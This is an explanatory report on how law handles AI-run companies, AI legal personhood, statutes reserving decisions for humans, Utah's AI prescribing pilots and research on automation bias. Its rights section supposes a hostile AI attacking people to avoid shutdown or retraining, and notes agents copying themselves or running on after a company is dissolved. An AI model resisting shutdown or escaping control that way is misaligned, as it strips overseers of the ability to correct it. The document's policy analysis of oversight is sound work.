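At the company in He's study, the human bottleneck in writing code had nearly disappeared by April 2026. The bottleneck moved to review, then shrank because the company accepted less human review. All of this took less than a year. Across the wider group of developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, the bottleneck had moved to the work between coding and release, and most of it was still there in spring 2026.

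At the AI labs, people now spend less of their effort writing code and more of it directing and judging the code. At Anthropic, AI began to take over some of the directing within six months. The human share of the work has shrunk much faster than the time research takes. In the sciences, the bottleneck has moved towards testing, and for many scientists it has grown. At Epoch, people still do most of the judging because the models aren't good enough at it, so that bottleneck could shrink with the next model.

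How fast AI replaced human decision-making depended a great deal on what happened when someone skipped the human step. A software company can merge code that nobody has read, keep working and find out later whether the review mattered, even though O-ring models treat every step as essential. But a biologist who skips the experiment has no result to publish and only adds another untested hypothesis to the backlog.

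## Can an AI own, sign and be sued without a human?

A software company owns its code, so it can merge changes that nobody has read. Most other decisions require outsiders to cooperate, and they want somebody they can hold to the deal. A manufacturer ships a scanner only if it can sue someone for payment. The buyer therefore needs legal standing. Lawyers call anyone or anything with that standing a legal person.

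No AI system is a legal person yet (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). In practice, an agent with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can still spend the money without asking anyone. But if a thief empties the wallet, the agent can't sue to recover the coins, and if the agent takes a payment and delivers nothing, the customer can't sue the agent.

### How an AI signs today

An AI doesn't need legal standing to sign for somebody who has it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. When a hospital's AI agent orders gloves from a supplier's agent, the hospital and the supplier have a contract. A person has to sign only if the hospital's rules, the supplier or a special law requires it. For ordinary purchases,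 the human signature therefore stopped being a legal bottleneck long before AI agents existed.

In exchange for this convenience, the hospital has to answer for what its agent does. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility in a small-claims case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, but a higher court seems unlikely to let a company disclaim responsibility for its own website.

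A California statute, AB 316, applies a similar principle. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They aren't automatically liable, because they can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. For example, a hospital whose agent bought a faulty scanner could argue that the manufacturer was at fault, but it couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

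Companies are legal persons too, and English law has treated them as separate from their owners since an 1897 House of Lords ruling. But *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that responsibility for a company still leads back to identifiable people, who suffer if it breaks the law. With AI, there is no such person to punish, so the law currently looks for the people behind it.

### The laws against AI personhood

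Several US states have tried to rule out AI personhood permanently. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills to do so since 2022, and four that have enacted them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* describes where several other states stood at the end of June 2026.

| State | Latest reported status |
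|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Pending in June 2026, enacted by September |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 to 2 in March 2026; not among the enacted laws in September |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Pending in June 2026; not among the enacted laws in September |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026; not among the enacted laws in September |

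Idaho's law, introduced before ChatGPT existed, had little to do with AI. It also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. The newer bills deal with AI directly. Those in Ohio and Missouri declare that AI systems aren't sentient and would bar them from owning property, holding corporate office, marrying or bearing responsibility for harm. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI, which is also the aim of AB 316.

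The enacted bans change little at present because AI had no rights before them. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person, which judges in a common-law system could arguably do otherwise. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that the law violates the separation of powers.

These laws deny personhood to software, but they don't address whether a company, which is already a legal person, can let software make all its decisions. Ohio's bill would partly close this gap by barring AI from holding corporate office, but an AI could still run a business without a title if the human officers did whatever it recommended.

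### Putting a company around the software

Company law makes some forms of business easier to hand over to an AI than others. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that in the United States the managers of a corporation must be natural persons (humans), while other kinds of firm can be managed by a legal person, such as another company. An AI is neither a natural nor a legal person, but the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can write most of its rules themselves, and those rules can require the company to follow a program's instructions.

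The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out in 2014 how far this could go. His zero-member company takes four steps.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, the term for an LLC's owner.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The member transfers money to the company, along with the computers and any rights needed to run the software.
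4. The member resigns.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but it has no owner, and only the software makes its decisions. A human was essential for the first three steps but has no power after the fourth. If the company later does something terrible, the founder can't order it to stop, because a former member has no more authority over it than a stranger.

The fourth step is the weak point. Under a model law that many states use, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, and that if it couldn't, two companies could become each other's only member. Each company would then have a member, but no human would own either. This reading is clever, but the statutes' drafters were not thinking about software, and a judge who disliked the result could reject it in several ways. Delaware's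 LLC law, for example, generally dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless somebody steps in.

The company would also have to deal with institutions that ask for a human. An agent can fill in the form that creates an LLC, but the US tax authority expects a company applying for a tax number to name an individual as its "responsible party". Anti-money-laundering rules also generally require US banks to identify an individual who controls a new business customer. An agent that forms a company and opens an account has therefore either used a person's identity, with or without that person's knowledge, or found an institution that failed to check. If it used a person's identity, investigators will have that name to start with, even though the person may do nothing else for the company.

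Running a business day to day takes much less human involvement than this. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. But Luna isn't a legal person, so it can't be anyone's employer. Some person or company behind the shop must be bound by the staff's contracts, and would also have to pay if a falling shelf injured a customer.

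Most owners have no reason to take Bayern's fourth step. An owner who keeps legal ownership and lets the agent decide gets nearly all the same automation, keeps the profits and avoids problems with the bank.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a type of company designed for this arrangement. The Delaware House of Representatives' June draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which would have exactly one member and could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, though the draft rules out banking. Other states and countries would notice, because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware,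 including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

The member would have to sign the document that creates the company, put in enough money, and be able to shut the agent down. The member could also change the agent's training. If the agent disappeared, the member would have to run the business until it appointed another agent. These powers are substantial, but the draft doesn't require the member to approve the agent's ordinary business decisions. If an agent made 50,000 decisions a year and the member spent ten hours reviewing them, each decision would get less than three-quarters of a second of human attention on average.

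The owner doesn't have to be human either. During the trial period, only a company or similar organisation could apply, and it would become the AIC's sole member. It would have to name an individual as its contact, who could be a junior employee with no authority over the agent. The draft doesn't let one AIC be the member of another, but its rule on forming an AIC doesn't mention an ordinary company placed between them. The committee that reviews applications could reject such a structure if it noticed.

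Many legal claims depend on proving that somebody knew a fact or intended a result, which is difficult when the decision-maker is a neural network. Under an unusual clause in the draft, a court would presume that the agent and its company knew any fact the agent holds or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. If an AIC sold a hospital a scanner with a forged safety certificate, the hospital could argue fraud without first settling whether software can have intentions.

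But the hospital could normally collect only from the AIC, since owning the company doesn't by itself make the member liable for its debts. If the AIC has enough capital, the member is also protected against claims that the company was just its instrument. That protection disappears if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knew or should have known that it was operating outside its stated purpose. The owner of an equipment dealer would therefore have good reason to check that it was still dealing in equipment, but less reason to check how well it did so. Owners could also spread their business over many thinly funded AI companies, a danger that Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes.

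The proposal would allow only temporary tests, each approved by a committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's attorney general and chief justice. Tests would last at most two years and the whole programme 30 months. If the secretary of state reasonably suspected wrongdoing, they could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved. The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, this definition would let an AIC sell to a hospital but not to a patient, and a shop like Luna's would have to turn away ordinary customers.

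During the trial, Delaware would probably have more control over an AIC than over an ordinary LLC whose owner quietly obeys an AI agent, because officials could demand the AIC's records and stop it. The public would have much less information, because the draft exempts the records that companies submit from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) also points to a conflict of interest in how the plan reached the public. Its advocates were the official who would run the programme and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading its development.

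According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November, and it would need three-fifths of each house to pass. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the bill on 26 October.

### Argentina's company without staff

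Argentina's government, under President Javier Milei, has proposed a law that provides for "automated companies". Article 14 of the draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines these as companies that carry on their business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and need no employees or other human resources for their ordinary operation. Newspapers call them companies without humans, which goes further than the draft's text. An automated company would have to include the word *Automatizada* in its name and use its own assets to pay for any harm its systems caused.

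The company in the draft would have no staff, but it would still have owners, which Bayern's scheme removes. Article 1 requires one or more persons to contribute to the company and bear its losses, and the company's founding document must identify them. Those persons can be companies, so there might be several companies between this one and the nearest human owner. If somebody used the company to break the law, a court could set aside its separate legal personality and make the people controlling it pay.

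Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, similarly said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media had exaggerated the plan and that AI was still not a legal subject in Argentina. He would go further than the government and give AI legal personality to regulate it.

Other lawyers, interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), are more alarmed and call the plan a leap into the void that could turn the country into a laboratory of impunity. Their worry makes sense even though these companies would still have owners. If an automated company with few assets injures someone, the victim may know who owns it and still recover very little.

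The government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May, and Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported the Senate's debate on it in June. The bill had not become law by late September. A competing proposal in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), would also allow automated companies but adds rules on human responsibility and on identifying the real owners.

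### Would people be safer if AI had some rights?

The Delaware and Argentine plans are mainly about business. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein instead favor giving AI some legal standing because it might stop powerful AI systems from attacking people. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes that advanced AI should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. It leaves out political rights such as voting.

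The argument starts from an AI whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch it off or retrain it at will, and it can own nothing, it has little to gain from behaving well and might do better by attacking first. People can work this out too, which gives them a reason to attack before the AI does. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off with peace.

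Some invented numbers show how trade could change the AI's choice. Each figure is what the AI gains.

| The AI's choice | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, with no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace and trade | 7 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whether people attack or keep the peace. If it can earn and keep money, and people keep the peace, then peace is worth 7 to the AI and attacking is worth only 5. People have a similar reason not to attack, since they would lose the AI's services. Contracts and property matter because neither side will trade if the other can take the goods without paying.

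The table also shows the argument's weaknesses. Even with trade, the AI does better by attacking if it expects an attack, so rights help only if it believes that people will keep respecting them. A legislature could later cancel those rights. If a more capable AI could gain 8 by attacking, the 7 it gets from peace would no longer be enough to prevent an attack. Trade would also be worth less to an AI that no longer needed anything people could sell it. The proposal therefore works best for AI systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still depend on people. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a panacea, and present them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI.

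Together with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, they have also proposed a more cautious arrangement, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI would run. The A-corp would link an agent's actions to a human owner and give courts a fixed entity to hold liable, even if the agent copied itself or vanished. Because the AI would need the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, a fine might change its behaviour. This deterrent effect is the least certain part of the proposal, since a fine might do little to deter an agent that is about to finish its task or expects a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested whether current models respond to such penalties.

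Hoel and Aguirre took the opposite position in November 2026, calling for an identifiable person in real control of every company. Delaware's draft would give the authorities a name, but it would not ensure that the named person had real control. It defines an AI agent as software that works without routine human supervision, so that person would usually learn about a decision after the agent had carried it out, if at all. To have real control, the person would need enough knowledge and power to change what the agent does. A company whose agent makes thousands of decisions a day could meet that standard for its budget and main policies, but not for each transaction without slowing the agent to human speed.

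Neither side has much evidence. Partly for that reason, AI Frontiers opposes blanket bans and suggests small trials, but it accepts that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood. It also acknowledges the strongest objection to Salib and Goldstein, that a hostile AI could use property and contracts to build wealth and power at everyone else's expense. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates practical reasons for personhood, such as accountability, from moral ones, such as the AI's own worth, and finds neither sufficient yet.

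*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers some reassurance about AI-run companies. A state can dissolve any company it has created, so it has an off-switch for an AI-run company that it doesn't have for a natural person. After dissolution, the company can no longer sign contracts or defend its property in court, but the software keeps running until somebody finds the computers, and a copy may already be managing another company under another state's law.

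The case for a human owner who can actually stop the agent seems stronger for now. This arrangement keeps most of the A-corp's promised benefits, since the company can still pay damages and sign contracts, and it doesn't depend on an untested theory of how AI responds to incentives. The case for letting AI own property would become stronger if people could no longer switch such systems off, but by then they would also find it harder to keep their promises to punish or protect AI.

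### Is one permissive state enough?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning AI-run businesses would fail. If the United States doesn't give these businesses a legal home, they write, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay runs Norm Ai, so both have an interest in the conclusion. But in 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who considered companies controlled by algorithms a serious danger, also argued that governments would struggle to stop them. Companies can easily move their registration, and governments that earn fees from registrations have little reason to drive them away.

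A personhood ban is easy to get round in this way. Suppose an AIC from Delaware sells bookkeeping services to a clinic in Tennessee. Tennessee's law stops its courts from treating the agent as a person, but the clinic's contract is with the company. US states ordinarily recognise companies from other states and apply the home state's law on who may manage them, so Tennessee's ban would not apply. Some states have even created a similar route themselves. Quinn notes that several have laws recognising businesses governed by blockchain software, and they include Utah and Tennessee, which both ban AI personhood.

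Delaware's draft would help such companies spread. It would let the committee make agreements with regulators in other states and countries, so that AICs could operate there and companies authorised elsewhere could join Delaware's programme. An automated company from Argentina might then gain access to Delaware even though Delaware's legislature had never debated Argentine company law.

However, forming a company in a place with favourable laws gives an agent little more than a legal identity. The agent still needs customers, suppliers, a bank and usually some property, and the governments of the places where it finds them can set conditions. Tennessee could pass a different law that barred AI-managed companies from doing business in the state, or required a local resident to answer for them. Licensing rules and laws that require human decisions also apply where the work happens, wherever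 the company was formed.

A large AI developer with offices and customers in California also can't escape liability for its own conduct by registering its agents elsewhere. If an AIC's agent injured a stranger in California who had never agreed to Delaware's courts, the victim could probably sue in California. AB 316 would then stop the AI's developer or user from arguing in defense that the AI acted autonomously. Delaware's draft protects the member as an owner, but under its express terms, membership doesn't shield anyone from liability for their own conduct.

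One permissive jurisdiction is therefore enough to defeat a ban on AI-run companies that depends on where a company is registered, but other states can still enforce rules about what happens within their borders if they can find out who is breaking them. An AIC would be easy to identify because its name must include those letters. An ordinary LLC that follows an AI agent's instructions looks like any other LLC, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who owns and controls them.

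A ban on AI legal personhood could fail even if every country adopted it. An AI agent, or the people profiting from it, could pay someone a few hundred dollars a month to own a company on paper and sign whatever documents they are sent. The company would have an identifiable human owner, a bank account and a tax number, and it would break no personhood law. A registrar can check the owner's passport in minutes, but finding out whether the owner controls anything would require examining how the company makes its decisions.

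## When the law requires a human decision, does the human still decide?

A company registrar may accept just an owner's name, even if the owner does nothing. Other laws require a person to make the decision, or at least to be able to overrule the machine that made it.

### Which decisions the law reserves for people

Professional licences are the oldest of these rules. Only a licensed professional may write a prescription, represent a client in court or, in many places, approve the drawings for a bridge. An AI can do all the preparation, but a licence holder has to sign, and can lose the licence for signing carelessly.

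Legislators are still adding such rules. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a physician or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, as a refused loan does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to review the case and can contest the decision.

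A bank might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk sign off on refusals based on a credit score, so that the decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, this does not work if the clerk lacks the authority or competence to change the decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI that the act classes as high-risk, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine. But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list,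 where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Compliance was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

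### How a court looked past the human step

The case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, tested whether a formal human decision was enough to satisfy Article 22. A bank refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't know SCHUFA's method.

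In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would have no effective protection from either the scoring company or the bank.

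The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in a case involving Uber eight months earlier. Uber's software suspected several drivers of fraud, and Uber said that its staff had reviewed their cases before it dismissed the drivers. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic.

Under these rulings, Article 22 still covers a decision that a person signs if an automated system has already determined the result. But the Court of Justice didn't say how often staff must overturn a score for the decision to count as theirs, so a lender whose staff overturn one score in ten can't be sure whether the score or the staff member counts as deciding. The right also depends on someone finding out how a company made its decision and being willing to sue.

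Governments can relax the rule too. Britain did so in 2025 for most decisions that don't involve sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement over the package's content had delayed a vote by member states.

### When the machine diagnoses better than the doctor

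The case for relaxing such rules is strongest where AI outperforms the licence holder, and medicine now has some examples. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

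A generalist would normally refer the hardest of these patients to a specialist, so the emergency cases are the fairer comparison. The gap there is still 33 percentage points. The study is good evidence about diagnosis but much weaker evidence about treating patients without a doctor, because simulated patients don't get worse while waiting for a test and aren't harmed by a wrong diagnosis.

In an ordinary hospital, a licensed person must usually sign before anyone acts on the system's diagnosis. If the doctor always agrees, the signature adds delay without improving accuracy. If the doctor overrules the system whenever the two disagree, the combination is only as accurate as the doctor alone, which is 47% on the emergency cases, compared with 80% for the system.

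Real doctors fall in between. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old now, but the trial shows that doctors may gain very little from an adviser that outperforms them.

### Utah's test of AI prescribing

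Utah has begun to relax its licensing rules for AI. Under a 2024 law, a state office can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. The office's first agreement on clinical care was with Doctronic, whose chatbot began handling prescription renewals in January 2026. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor.

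The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract.

The agreement withdraws doctors from the process in steps, and Utah has approved other companies on the same pattern.

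| Company | What the AI may do | Doctor approves each one first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | First 250 in each group of drugs | Soon after the AI issues the renewal | Random sample |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne creams and gels for new patients | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% sample each month |

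Nolla's app, which Utah authorised this autumn, goes further than the renewal pilots because it prescribes treatments that no doctor has already prescribed to the patient. It uses a questionnaire and photographs of the patient's face, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it can choose only from pre-approved treatments. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written permission, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

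Doctronic has published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed ones, which left about 3% that neither physician would approve on the information the AI had gathered. When the AI declined to renew, the physicians thought it was overcautious 31% of the time.

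Those results are encouraging, but the sample was small. Even if one renewal in a thousand caused serious harm, a sample of 250 would have a 78% chance of including no such case. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state has since begun an independent review.

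On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the experiment. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still checking every renewal. It also pointed out that the board's role was advisory. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said members had learned of the programme from the news. A joint letter on the American College of Physicians' website asks for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any AI makes renewal decisions by itself.

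After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor had approved every renewal in the published results, despite headlines about prescribing without a doctor. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the state would have to make a new decision to continue it. Meanwhile, in its *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that a limited permission for AI in healthcare can quickly become much broader.

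Federal law may limit which requirements a state can waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every AI prescription, even in the last phase, goes out under the licence of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set in advance. Utah is therefore keeping the doctor's name on each prescription while ending the requirement that the doctor look at it. The slides suggest licensing AI itself as one long-term possibility, with a federal evaluation followed by a supervised "digital residency".

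### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

How much Utah loses by withdrawing its doctors depends on how many errors they would have caught. Several researchers have tested this by planting mistakes in a machine's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor received six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

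In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

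These experiments probably exaggerate how often bad advice misleads people, because no hospital would buy a system that was wrong on half its cases. In a study of 28 pathology specialists, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found that wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate only 7% of the time, and that the AI improved accuracy overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

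But rarer errors can also be harder to notice. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching pictures for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who checks a very reliable AI is also looking for something rare, so improving the AI can make its human checker miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

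People also reject good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so the predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was.

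Outside the laboratory, reviewers sometimes barely look at the cases they decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, low-cost tests and helped it pay doctors faster. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval was nominal, whether or not the computer was right.

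Automation bias complicates Utah's plan to use doctors' agreement with the AI to decide when to stop checking it, because the bias itself increases agreement. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000. Yet according to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI 91% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. A score of 98% could mean that Legion's AI is excellent, that its cases are easy, or that its reviewers defer to it. The state could tell these apart by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's answer.

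### Who takes the blame

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight that most of the policies call for. The requirement still makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend. An agency can tell the public that an official makes the final decision, so it faces less pressure to prove that the algorithm is accurate or fair. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

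This argument is a good reason not to approve a bad algorithm just because someone will supervise it, but a weaker reason to remove the supervisors of an algorithm already in use. A reviewer who catches one error in five still prevents some harm, and removing the reviewer wouldn't require anyone to fix the errors they miss.

The reviewer may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

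In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had also given one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

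A physician in the last phase of a Utah pilot could be in a similar position after a harmful prescription renewal they never saw. The state requires the companies to insure themselves against AI errors and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly, so the physician shouldn't have to bear the whole cost. But the prescription is still issued under the physician's licence. Mello says the courts have yet to work out who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

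### Making human review count

Better design can make reviewers more effective, and the first requirement is that a rejection stops something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software carries on, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. A hospital could test its gate by having the director reject a purchase and checking whether the order still goes out.

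Reviewers also rely less on bad advice if they have to think before they take it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that require this, for example by making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the AI's advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which may be one reason companies seldom use them.

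Extra duties can make reviewers worse at catching AI errors. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Beck and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct every error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Employers might therefore do well to choose sceptical reviewers and have someone else make the corrections.

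Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags. This gives screeners something to find regularly and shows managers how often they miss it. Where an AI rarely makes errors, a hospital could similarly plant known mistakes in the AI's recommendations, as long as it removed any that reviewers missed.

Reviewers also need practice at the underlying work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall, but the result suggests that doctors may become worse at spotting what the machine misses.

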